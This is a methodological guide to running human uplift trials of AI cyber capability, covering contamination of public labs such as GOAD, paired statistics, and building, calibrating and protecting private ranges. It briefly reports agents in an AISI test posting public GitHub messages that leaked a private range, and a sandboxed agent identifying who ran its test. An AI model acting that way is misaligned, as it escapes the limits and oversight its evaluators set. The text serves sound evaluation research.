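A designer can test whether memorised names and passwords help a particular model by running it alone on the original lab and on renamed copies. All versions should come from the same software. DreadGOAD differs from Orange Cyberdefense's GOAD in many ways, so a renamed DreadGOAD copy should be compared with DreadGOAD's own version that has the original names.

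A complete attack takes hours and gives only one result, so dividing the lab into short tasks is more efficient. Each task has a starting account and a goal, such as taking over a particular server. The model attempts each task once on the original lab and once on an altered copy, always on a fresh build and with no mention of GOAD in the prompt. The designer should spread the tasks over several copies, in case one has unusually easy passwords.

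In an invented test with 50 tasks, the results are:

| | Succeeds on copy | Fails on copy |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on original | 22 | 12 |
| Fails on original | 3 | 13 |

The model completes 34 tasks on the original (68%) and 25 on the copies (50%), a difference of 18 percentage points. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *b* the number that the model completes only on the original, and *d* the number that it completes only on the copy. Then:

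Difference = (*b* − *d*) / *n*

Standard error = √(*b* + *d* − (*b* − *d*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here the standard error is about 7.3 points, and the approximate 95% confidence interval is 4 to 32 points. If the designer had treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the interval would have been −1 to 37 points. Pairing the results by task helps because differences in difficulty that are common to both versions no longer obscure the effect of the names.

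Even if a model does clearly better on the original lab than on altered copies, memory may not explain the whole difference. The model can guess some of the original passwords from the *Game of Thrones* theme, but copies with random names offer no such clues. Copies based on another famous story would be a fairer comparison.

Suppose the model completes 6 tasks only on the original and 5 only on the copies. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval from −11 to 15. This is a null result, but memorised names and passwords could still be adding up to 15 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 340 tasks, if the model's results differed between versions at the same rate. GOAD probably can't supply that many different tasks, and repeating the same ones would help less.

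The test's other major gap is that it can't detect memory of the route, and adding tasks wouldn't fix this. Suppose a model would complete 15 of 50 tasks on a lab with unfamiliar routes, but remembering GOAD's routes raises this to 25. It would complete 25 on the original and 25 on the renamed copies, so the test would show no difference even though 10 successes on each came from recall. A third version with changed routes could expose this, but it might also be harder than the original. To measure the difference in difficulty, the designer would need people who have never used GOAD, or a model trained before the walkthroughs appeared, to attempt both versions.

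A physics benchmark called PARAMETR-Bench uses a related design. *Is procedural generation really contamination resistant* (2026) describes generating tasks from random starting numbers called seeds, then publishing the tasks from one set of seeds and keeping those from another set private. The author tested models on both sets before publication could affect them, and plans to repeat the comparison with later models. This baseline is useful because it shows whether one set was easier to begin with.

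However, a null result would be weaker evidence than the author suggests that the benchmark resists contamination even after direct exposure. The published tasks might never have entered the later models' training data. If they did, a model might have learned something about the generator that helped equally on both sets. The sample is also effectively smaller than the count of about 1,900 grading criteria per run, because the criteria come from only 16 tasks and an early mistake in a task can cause several later criteria to fail. For the same reason, a designer who tests GOAD shouldn't count every stage of one long attack as an independent result.

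### Recognising a renamed lab

A model may recognise GOAD even without its original names. A renamed copy still has five machines in two forests and three domains, and more than 50 planted weaknesses. A real network that small would rarely have three domains, let alone so many different mistakes. The copy may also contain traces of the original, such as an old name in a script comment or an unchanged document on a shared drive. The designer should search every finished machine for the original names, not just the configuration files.

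The designer can test whether the model recognises the copy by revealing it in stages, first the new host names, then the machines and their roles, then the permissions between accounts. At each stage, the designer asks the model whether it recognises the network and what it would attack next. As with the recall questions, the designer needs unrelated networks for comparison, because GOAD is an obvious guess for any small, badly configured Active Directory lab. A model that answers "GOAD" for nine of ten renamed copies but also for eight of ten unrelated networks is probably guessing.

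The copy is much less useful if a participant or model recognises it. A participant who learns that the network is a version of GOAD can find a walkthrough and match the new names to the old ones, which a model could do in seconds. A model may also follow a familiar route without naming the lab, so failing the recognition test doesn't show that memorised details no longer help it. If a model recognises the copy, the designer should change the routes or use a different network.

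### Generating a new network

The most thorough alteration replaces the whole network. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) describes a program that generates realistic graphs of Active Directory networks. The program first creates users, computers and groups and sorts them into levels of privilege, following Microsoft's guidelines. It then adds the permissions and logins that the guidelines allow. Finally, it adds mistakes. Some privileged users log in to less secure computers, where an attacker could steal their credentials, and some ordinary users get permissions over computers that should be out of their reach. Whoever runs the program sets how common each kind of mistake is.

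ADSynth can generate a network of 100,000 nodes in about 21 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues compared one such network with a university's real directory of similar size. In the generated network, 0.02% of ordinary users had a route to full control, close to the university's figure. In both networks, most of the shortest routes passed through bottlenecks. The generated logins were less realistic. Each of the generated network's 30 most active users was logged in to more than 17 computers, whereas many of the university's top 30 were logged in to fewer than two.

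Copying this level of security could make a range far too hard. With about 30,000 users, 0.02% is six people, so a participant who starts from a random account would almost certainly fail with or without a model. The designer would have to choose a starting account from which the participant can progress.

ADSynth's output is a file that BloodHound can display, not a set of machines. To turn it into a range, the designer still has to:

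1. Cut the graph down to a size that the available computers can run, keeping at least one complete route.
2. Build the machines and create the accounts, groups and permissions.
3. Choose the passwords, software, files and network rules, which the graph doesn't specify.
4. Simulate logged-in users wherever the graph shows a login, so that there are credentials to steal.
5. Add other common weaknesses, such as guessable passwords and badly configured certificate templates.
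6. Attack the finished network to check the intended routes and look for unintended ones.

*Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes software that builds randomised practice machines for students, because a fixed machine loses much of its value once somebody publishes a solution. A teacher can ask SecGen for a machine with one flaw that lets an attacker in and another that gives full control, without specifying either flaw. The program chooses suitable flaws at random, fills in details such as usernames and passwords, and builds the virtual machines. To use SecGen with ADSynth, a designer would have to write software that translates ADSynth's graph into SecGen's format, and probably new modules for Active Directory weaknesses.

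Nakata and Otsuka's *CyExec* reduces the computing power needed for randomised scenarios by using containers instead of full virtual machines. Knossos, a tool from the security company Praetorian, analyses a customer's cloud systems and builds decoys with similar names and settings, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. It starts with the attacker's goal and works backwards to lay out a path, which is also a sensible way to make sure that a generated range has a solution.

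Randomised networks can also help catch cheating. Schreuders and colleagues report that the 2014 picoCTF contest gave teams different flags and detected 1,081 attempts to share them. In an uplift trial, each participant could get a copy with different passwords, and anyone who tried a password from another participant's copy would probably have got it from that person. If the networks also differ in structure, some will be harder than others. The designer should then give each network to one person in each arm, so neither arm gets more of the hard ones.

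## Deciding on, building and protecting a private range

A private range has a design and solution that nobody has published, so a model can't have memorised them from public sources. An altered copy of a public lab still keeps much of the original. A trial needs a private range if it is meant to estimate how many percentage points a model adds to an attacker's chances of success, or to inform a decision about releasing a model. Pilot work doesn't need one, and comparisons between models sometimes do.

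### Which trials need one

A pilot can run on GOAD because it tests recruitment, logging, the web filter and the instructions, which work the same way on any range. However, the team shouldn't use success rates from a public lab to decide how many people to recruit. In the earlier invented case where only the AI arm benefits from recall, the public-lab rates are 55% with AI and 10% without, and the standard formula gives about 14 people per arm. The true rates are 25% and 10%, which require about 97 per arm. A team that recruited 14 per arm and then ran the trial on a private range would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the true uplift.

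A public lab is usually adequate for comparing two interfaces to the same model, because both draw on the same memory. Comparing different models on one is riskier. Suppose two models would each raise success to 25% on an unpublished network, but on GOAD one model's recall turns 40% of would-be failures into successes and the other's only 10%. The measured rates would be 55% and 32.5%, and the 22.5-point gap would come entirely from memory. An altered copy of the lab with new attack routes may be enough for comparing models, and it costs less than building a new range.

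An estimate of absolute uplift needs a target with no available solution. A lab published after the model's knowledge cutoff can work if nobody in the trial can look up the solution, but only until the next model is released.

Release decisions need the same kind of estimate, because results from a public lab can mislead in either direction. Low uplift on GOAD isn't reassuring if the control arm may have found the walkthrough. High uplift justifies more testing but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Evaluators often get only a short period with a model before its release, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), so a range that takes months to build has to be built before the model is available. A single range is also weak evidence, since its network may happen to suit the model.

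### The case for a private range

No check on a public target can rule out recall, because a model that has memorized the attack path could still pass. The problem grows as walkthroughs and logs accumulate, so a series of trials on GOAD could show rising uplift even if the models had become no more helpful on real networks.

A private range also has two benefits unrelated to the model's training. The control arm can use the open web, as attackers do, without finding the answer. Researchers can also recruit people who have practised on GOAD, who are often the skilled testers they most want to study.

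### The case against

An obvious objection to a private range is the work needed to build it. Experts took five months to build Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. If three people worked on it full time, which is only a guess, they spent about 2,400 hours. A ten-hour trial with 97 people in each of two arms uses 1,940 hours of participants' time, so the range could easily take more hours than the trial. Building can be faster if a team starts from a tested reference design. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a team that did this and took under three months to build networks imitating a power grid for a training exercise with more than 200 participants. A private range can reuse an existing design for its servers and networking, but its attack route has to be new.

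A more serious objection is that a private range is more likely to have undiscovered faults. Thousands of people have attacked GOAD, while perhaps a dozen will test a private range before the trial starts. AISI has far more experience than most trial teams and still makes mistakes. In some runs of a test in July 2026, a misconfigured prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the range without going beyond the intended task, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. When GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy, a setup error gave it a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even a range with no faults may be too hard for both arms of the trial.

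Readers have to take the builder's word for almost everything about a private range, so a sceptic could fairly say that it replaces a known bias with several unknown ones. If a contractor copied half the route from a public lab, or a sponsor showed the range to the model's developer, the published results might look no different. By contrast, anyone who suspects a flaw in a GOAD trial can rebuild the lab and check.

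For measuring absolute uplift, the case for a private range is still stronger than the case for a public lab. A team can find a private range's faults by having more people attack it and letting outsiders inspect it under confidentiality, but more testing of a public lab doesn't settle whether a model remembered the attack route. Secrecy alone is little evidence that a range is sound, though, and an untested private range may well be worse than GOAD. A team that can't afford to build a range, test it and recruit enough people should use an altered copy of a public lab and make a narrower claim.

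### Who has built unpublished targets

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). The model solved 11: both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The model is long out of date, but the spread of difficulty is worth copying because participants in a trial are then less likely to all fail or all succeed.

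Irregular has since built a private set of longer scenarios, which it describes in *CyScenarioBench*. Some include simulated employees who vary in how easily an attacker can fool them, security tools that respond to the attack, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. The company explains its method in detail but gives no success rates for models or people, so an outsider can't tell how hard the scenarios are.

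Irregular does publish scores from another suite, FrontierCyber. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the suite's individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so those tasks can no longer measure improvement. On tasks about evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, which suggests that a range with working security monitoring would stay difficult for longer.

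AISI discloses more. "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. AISI credits SpecterOps, the security company that makes BloodHound, with expertise in designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. US and UK evaluators have both used The Last Ones. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four publicly released closed models had solved it by July 2026, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had solved it in 1 of 10.

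Zero Energy is a tougher target than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no route to full control planted by its builders. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI developed it in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network.

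All these results come from AI systems working alone, but they matter for uplift trials. If people in the AI arm can hand the whole task to a model that always completes it, the model's recall of training data can hardly inflate the measured uplift. The main reason to keep the range secret is then to stop the control arm from finding a solution.

### Choosing the attacks and the route

The techniques in the range should come from real incidents, because the range stands in for real companies. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with records of past breaches, and chose seven typical attack chains. They favoured chains that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. An uplift trial should drop the last criterion. Choosing attacks that a model will probably help with is a good way to look for danger, but it makes the average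 uplift look larger than it is.

Incident reports are public too, so the report on a breach partly serves as a walkthrough for a range that copies it exactly. Irregular's method avoids this. Its staff study an incident, note the attackers' decisions and constraints, and turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible paths to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new network around the tree. A designer could go further by combining the initial break-in from one incident with the theft of an administrator's account from another.

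The route also has to make sense as a whole. Ghanem describes, as an example, a PDF on one machine that reveals how another part of the network works, and argues that software which assembles ranges from ready-made parts rarely produces such clues. Ghanem also criticises ranges built for training people because they offer few choices and little to confuse the player. Real networks are full of files and accounts that lead nowhere, so a private range needs plenty of them too.

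The range should also have at least one route that the builders know works. Leaving out a planted route, as AISI did with Zero Energy, is more realistic and suits a test of the strongest models. In a trial with novices, though, the whole control arm might fail, and without a known route the researchers couldn't tell whether the range was hard or impossible.

An Active Directory range should use full virtual machines, because the lighter containers that most hacking challenges use don't work well with Windows or with realistic network monitoring. AISI runs its virtual machines on its own physical servers.

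### Testing and calibration

People who had no part in the design should then attack the range, using only the exact instructions, starting account and software that participants will receive. Any of these can be wrong even when the range itself is sound, as happened with AISI's misconfigured prompts. AISI has since added checks that each task is correctly specified and that its intended route works.

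AI agents are useful extra testers because they may find shortcuts that the builders missed. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts would therefore cost less than a day of an expert's time. The team should run this test with an open-weight model on its own servers, because using a hosted model would send the design to an outside company before the trial begins.

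A private range is harder to calibrate. Ghanem points out that popular public challenges come with a free human baseline because hundreds of people have attempted them, whereas the builder of a private range has to pay for one. Even AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its shorter cyber tasks by May 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and its 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate. Expert times are also a poor guide to whether a novice would finish at all.

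The people in the calibration should resemble the trial's participants, work without AI and take no part in the trial. A small group gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If none of ten people finishes, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, or as high as 14% if none of 20 does (the upper 95% limits). The team should therefore look at where people get stuck as well as how many finish. A control success rate between 10% and 40% leaves room for the model to help and lowers the risk that everyone fails. If the range is too hard, the team can start participants further along the chain.

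Designers should adjust the range using only results from people working without AI. If they keep changing it until people fail and the model succeeds, the trial will measure uplift that their changes created.

### Checking that the range is original

A builder under time pressure may reuse an old lab, perhaps without seeing this as a problem. SpecterOps sells dozens of ready-made scenarios to AI developers and governments, and *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026) advertises them as the company's "greatest hits" from real engagements. This makes the scenarios more realistic, but a buyer may get one that other customers have already run models on. The company's researchers also publish techniques and some lab configurations, and its website promotes one configuration for a Microsoft server-monitoring product. A buyer should ask for a custom scenario, or at least for a list of everyone who has used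 the ready-made one.

The contract can require builders to declare every lab, template and script they reused. The team should then check the declaration. It can search the finished machines for names, passwords and file contents from GOAD and other public labs. It can also draw the range as a graph of accounts, machines and permissions and compare this with graphs of public labs, which would expose a copy even if every name had been changed. An Active Directory network will normally share a few links with GOAD, but if the entire attack route matches, somebody has copied it.

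### How secrecy is lost

A range can leak at any point from the first design meeting onwards, and a leak is usually permanent.

| How the solution gets out | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider stores prompts and later trains on them | Contract terms against both, or a model on the team's own servers | The provider breaks the terms and nobody notices |
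| A participant posts a solution | Confidentiality agreement, different passwords for each person | The participant retells the route anonymously |
| A contractor reuses the design | Ban on reuse, list of past customers | The contractor reuses the idea with new names |
| Several studies use the same range | Record of every use, fixed retirement date | The range leaks before that date |
| An agent with web access posts something | No web access from the range, live monitoring | The agent finds a way out that nobody blocked |

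Leaks to providers are the hardest to prevent because the trial can't avoid the provider if the model is available only from its developer. A participant who pastes command output into the chat sends account names, passwords and machine addresses to the provider, and 40 participants together may send most of the solution. The contract should cover storage and training separately, since a provider can keep prompts without training on them. It should also cover exceptions for safety reviews, because misuse filters may flag hacking sessions and lead the provider to keep them. The team can avoid sending data to the developer only if the trial is studying an open-weight model, which the team can run on its own servers.

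The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of participants. If each of 80 people has a 1% chance of posting something useful, there is a 55% chance that at least one will. After three trials of that size on the same range, the chance is 91%. The 1% is invented, but a confidentiality agreement would have to work extremely well to make repeated use safe. If each participant's copy has different passwords, the team can at least trace a leak that includes those passwords.

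Repeated use can also spoil a range, even if nobody posts anything about it. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes Hack The Box's commercial AI range as a setting where models and people are "tested, refined, and retested". This is a sensible way to improve an agent, but after enough rounds the developer has fitted the agent to those particular targets, and its score becomes a weaker guide to how it would do on others.

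Agents can leak a range without human help. In AISI's July test, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used the instructions. Within a few days, the private range had something like a public walkthrough, and later runs were no longer independent of earlier ones. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

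A range that is cut off from the web can still reveal who runs it. In a separate experiment, AISI staff put an agent in a sandbox, and it identified the institute by name and worked out some of its recent research activities despite their countermeasures. A model that learns whose network it is on may realise that it is in a test, so the team should keep its own name and the range's name off the machines.

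### What marker strings can and cannot do

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that the team puts in its design documents, logs and files. Developers who know about it can remove any page containing it from their training data, and the team can search the web for it to find leaked copies. If a model without tools can complete the string from its first half, the model has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, because the second half is too long and random to guess.

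Not finding the canary string is weak evidence that the range hasn't leaked. A participant may describe the route in their own words or post a screenshot that crops the string out. A model may also have learned the route from a leaked document without memorising a random string that appeared there once. Filtering out documents that contain the string helps only if the developer does it, and it doesn't stop a person or agent from finding the leaked page on the web.

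The string can also reveal the test, because a model that finds a line of random characters in a company's files, next to a request not to train on them, will probably conclude that it is being evaluated. Ordinary-looking markers work better inside the range, such as an invented supplier or an invoice number that appears nowhere else. People are also more likely to repeat these in a write-up. The explicit string belongs in the design documents and stored logs, where developers' filters can find it but participants won't see it.

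Testing whether a model has seen a marker exposes the marker to outside companies. Typing half of it into a hosted model sends that half to the provider, and searching the web for it sends it to a search company. If a later model produces the string, the team can't tell whether it leaked from the range or from the test. The team should therefore make many markers, use each for only one test and keep the rest private. It can also give different markers to each contractor and provider, so that it can trace a leaked document to whoever held that copy.

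### When to retire a range

The team should set a retirement date for the range before the first trial, when nobody has a result to protect. One or two trials within a year is a reasonable limit. The team should stop using the range immediately if a leak is confirmed or a model completes a marker.

The date when outsiders first see a range matters more than the range's age. If the team first shows the range to outsiders in March 2027, a model whose knowledge cutoff is in February can't have memorised it, even if a participant posts the solution in April. For that model, the team would only have to prevent lookups of the solution. A model with a later cutoff might have trained on the solution. The team should therefore record when each provider, contractor and participant first saw the range, and when anyone first used a hosted model to test it.

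A range can also become too easy to be useful. Claude Mythos Preview first solved The Last Ones in April 2026, and models solved its much harder successor, Zero Energy, the first time AISI tested them on it. At that pace, the strongest models may solve a range built for them before anyone leaks it. A team planning yearly trials should start building the next range while the current one is in use.

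### Private does not mean unfamiliar

Keeping a range private prevents a model from learning about that specific range in training, but the model may still know the general techniques needed to attack it. An uplift trial should count that general knowledge as part of the help the model gives. Irregular writes that its unseen scenarios keep models from relying on "memorized exploitation patterns", which would be an odd aim for an uplift trial because such patterns can be general techniques.

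A new range can overstate uplift even if no solution has leaked, because it may resemble other labs more than it resembles real networks. People who build labs share habits. A file on a shared drive usually contains a clue, an account with an unusual name usually matters, and each stolen password usually opens the next machine. A model trained on hundreds of walkthroughs may have learned these habits and could use them on a range it has never seen. They would help far less on a company network where nearly every file is irrelevant. Experienced CTF players have learned the same habits, so a control arm full of them could instead make the measured uplift too low.

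Before the trial, the team can test whether the range's weaknesses are easier to guess than those of real networks. It gives an open-weight model the host names and a starting account, and asks for the ten most likely weaknesses. It then asks the same about several real networks, using anonymised findings from past penetration tests. If the model correctly guesses six of the range's weaknesses but only two on a typical real network, the builders should add more irrelevant material and move some weaknesses to less obvious places.

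## Making a trial checkable when its range is secret

Keeping a range private stops models from memorising its solution, but it also stops readers from examining the network used in the trial. How much that matters depends on whether they want to re-run the analysis on the same data, repeat the trial on the same range, or test the finding on a different range.

| Check | What outsiders need | Effect of secrecy |
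|---|---|---|
| Re-run the analysis | Each participant's results and the analysis code | Small, although the raw logs give away the solution |
| Repeat the trial on the same range | The range, the same version of the model and new participants | Blocks everyone except people the team admits |
| Test the finding on a different range | A full account of the method, and a range of their own | None, if the team describes its method well |

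Re-running the analysis can expose a miscalculation, or a main outcome that the researchers chose after seeing the results. Repeating the trial on the same range can show that the first result was a fluke, but if some quirk of the network favours the model, it will skew the repeat too. Only a trial on a different range can test the conclusion that matters most to governments, that the model helps people attack networks in general.

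Keeping the range secret therefore prevents only a repeat of the trial on the same range, which few people would attempt anyway. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that an uplift trial is not "a static benchmark", because each new model must be tested with a new group of participants. The model can also change. Another interviewee, who was working on a cyber trial, noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had stayed the same.

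### What a public range makes possible

The replication report for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* shows how much readers can check when nothing is secret. Happe and Cito released their agent's code, the logs, the analysis scripts and a ready-made attack machine under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. One script turns the logs into the paper's results tables for each model, and a replay tool displays a past run without executing its commands, so readers can repeat most of the analysis without building GOAD.

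Readers can also use the logs to question the researchers' judgement. Professional penetration testers reviewed the runs and identified "almost-there" attacks, which failed because of a small mistake. In one kind, the agent opened a text file on a shared drive but missed the password hint in it. A reader who finds that label too generous can look up the run and reclassify it, which a table of passes and failures alone would not allow.

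Repeating the experiment takes more work. GOAD takes two to three hours to install, and running it with the attack machine requires at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding it after every run because the agent's attacks can damage it. They also had to switch virtualisation software because the first program was unstable.

Happe and Cito report that the developers of PentestGPT compared their system with an earlier version of Happe and Cito's agent. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* describes tests of nine models on GOAD, the lab Happe and Cito used. But two results aren't comparable just because they come from the same lab. Happe and Cito used version 3 of GOAD, gave the agent a list of possible usernames but no working account, and counted the accounts it took over. The later study used version 2, started each model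 with a working account, and measured the share of attack techniques it covered. A private trial that records such choices carefully could be easier to compare with others than a trial on a public lab that doesn't.

### Published logs as training data

But each published log also gives later models more to learn about the lab. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes saving AI agents' successful runs as JSON files, a common data format, and training models on them. Happe and Cito's logs are also JSON files. *Cyber-Zero* had to turn written solutions into simulated sessions before training on them, a step that real logs don't need.

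Solutions to hacking problems are in high demand as training data. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes one training collection with 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 problems from 543 competitions, and calls for standard ways to separate training tasks from evaluation tasks. If 50 participants in an uplift trial finish the range and the team publishes every session, such collections could quickly gain 50 more solutions.

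Withholding the logs also makes a trial harder to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass-or-fail scores can hide shortcuts, faults in the test and dangerous actions. In an uplift trial, the logs are also the best evidence of whether participants used a published solution. The sensible compromise is to let someone outside the team read the logs while the range is in use, and to publish them once the range is retired.

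### A description without the solution

The easiest way to make such a trial checkable is to publish everything about it that doesn't help anyone attack the range. This includes the number and types of machines, the access participants start with, the time limit, the number of stages, the tools available to each arm and the calibration results. Trial reports often omit such basics. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that readers can't tell from developers' reports on their models whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether the task was a multiple-choice exam.

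The team should also describe what it did about contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which answers can reach a model, and argue that keeping a test private blocks only one of them. It doesn't stop a model from finding the answer during the test, so they want researchers to record that risk for each run instead of certifying a benchmark once. They offer a short disclosure form on which "unknown" is a valid entry. An uplift trial could do the equivalent with an entry for each participant, marked "unknown" wherever the recording has a gap.

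Two people can fill in the same form differently. When two outside coders used Angulo and colleagues' scheme to classify published documents, their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about when a question applied. A trial team should therefore define each field with examples.

Readers can judge a range better if they also see a sample. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes a plan to publish items that were written for it but never used in the live test, including 10 to 20 grammar items per language. A range team could build one spare stage to the same standard as the rest and publish it with its solution. This might take a few extra days, and it would let outsiders judge the range's realism and difficulty.

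Readers still have to trust the team, which may publish its best stage and describe the others generously. More detail would help readers check the trial but could also help future participants. Someone who reads that the route involves certificate templates has a head start in the next trial, so the list of techniques should stay secret until the team stops using the range.

### Participants' results and the analysis code

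The team can also publish a table with one row per participant, giving the arm, experience level, stages completed, time taken and any stages aided by a lookup. With the table and the analysis code, anyone can reproduce the measured uplift or try a different main outcome. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results in this much detail wherever law and ethics permit. It also says that patterns in the results can suggest contamination but can't establish whether it occurred.

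Preparing the table takes little work, but removing names may not make it anonymous. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, each arm had only one person at one of the four experience levels, so a colleague who knew who took part could probably have picked out that person's row. Merging small groups and rounding the times reduce this risk. A more serious weakness is that the table contains the team's own scoring, so if the researchers missed a lookup, re-running their code will reproduce the mistake.

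*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days on a purpose-built range. Every participant had a separate copy of a company network with about 40 virtual machines and simulated staff activity. The researchers were studying cognitive biases. For example, they planted a useless file with a memorable name to see whether it distracted people. No group used an AI model, so the experiments can't measure uplift.

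Beltz and colleagues released survey answers, attackers' notes, keystrokes, command histories and intrusion alerts, which they put at about 5.6 terabytes. They also released network diagrams and a list of the services on each machine. Outsiders can reconstruct what an attacker did and compare it with what that person reported thinking at the time. The release doesn't include machine images, so outsiders would have to build their own version of the network to repeat an experiment.

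A release this detailed would make a private range unusable for further trials, because it describes the network and records how people attacked it. It is a good model for what to publish after the range is retired.

### A fingerprint registered in advance

A team that publishes its range later needs a way to show that it hasn't altered the files in the meantime. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and it should be practically impossible to make two different files with the same one. The team registers the fingerprint before the trial and releases the files afterwards, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

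Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says that a commitment must reveal nothing about its contents and that nobody should be able to substitute different contents later. A plain hash can fail the first requirement, because anyone who guesses the contents of a short file can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. The team should therefore add a long random string, called a salt, to each file before hashing it, and release the salt with the file.

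Fingerprinting each file separately lets the team release some files early, such as the participants' instructions, while keeping the solution secret. The team should fingerprint the build files, solution, instructions and scoring rules. It should also fingerprint the machine images used in the trial, because rebuilding Windows from the same build files won't produce an identical disk.

Anthropic uses the same idea in its public ledger of software flaws its models have found, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. An entry first shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds its severity assessment after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so the company can't quietly drop a mistaken finding. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed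 or listed the hash. A trial team should instead register its fingerprints on a site it can't edit, such as a preregistration service.

Fingerprints take almost no effort to produce, but they can't show that the range was original, that it worked or that participants actually attacked it. A team could also register three ranges, run a trial on each and release only the one with the most striking result. To prevent this, it should number its registrations and account for every one. Nobody can check a fingerprint if the team never releases the files, so an outside organisation should hold a copy with instructions to publish it on the retirement date.

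### Inspection and re-runs by a third party

An outside inspector can check much that a fingerprint can't show. The inspector attacks the range, looks for material copied from public labs, reads session logs and rescores them without seeing the team's scores. A full re-run with new participants would cost nearly as much as the original trial, so most teams will have to settle for an inspection.

Reading every session would also take too long in a trial with 97 people in each arm. The inspector could read a random quarter, or 48 of the 194 sessions, which would probably catch widespread scoring errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the team scored ten sessions wrongly, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 25% if it scored only one wrongly.

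The team must not choose the sample, because it could pick the cleanest sessions. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that would make the choice verifiable. The team would register a fingerprint of every log with several independent servers. A public network that emits a random value every three seconds would then determine the sample, using a value generated after the team registered. Anyone can check the draw afterwards if at least one required server is honest and the network's operators don't collude in large enough numbers to predict its values.

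The protocol can't show whether sessions are missing from the list, so the inspector should compare the list with payment records. A team could also make several secret draws and reveal only the most flattering, so the protocol allows only one registration, under a name agreed in advance. In one of Karamuk and colleagues' examples, 10 of 1,000 items are bad and each draw samples 10% of them all. A single draw misses every bad item 35% of the time, but with five draws, the chance that at least one misses them all is 88%. For most trials, it is enough for the team to hand over the fingerprints before the inspector draws the sample. The full protocol is worth using if readers may suspect the team and the inspector of colluding.

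Anthropic's flaw-finding programme shows that outsiders can check security work confidentially, but their time is scarce. Six security companies try to reproduce the flaws that Anthropic's models report. By November 2026, they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of the ones they reviewed. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the programme's pace.

Choosing an inspector is also difficult. SpecterOps advertises its ranges as a "neutral, independently operated proving ground", but a team that bought its range from the company should ask someone else to inspect it. Any inspector could also leak details of the range, and is one more organisation that readers have to trust. The contract should let the inspector publish a critical conclusion without the team's approval. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that contracts can protect publishing rights,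 but they warn that this depends on how much each side needs the other.

### A public generator with secret settings

If the team builds the range with a software generator, it can publish the generator and keep only the settings secret. Outsiders can then generate their own networks, attack them and see how difficulty varies, which makes it much easier to test the finding on a different range. When the team retires the range, it releases the settings so that anyone can rebuild the same network. Angulo and colleagues list regenerating a test from a published generator among the remedies for models that have learned the test's general pattern. A generator takes more work to build than a single range, so it makes most sense for a series of trials.

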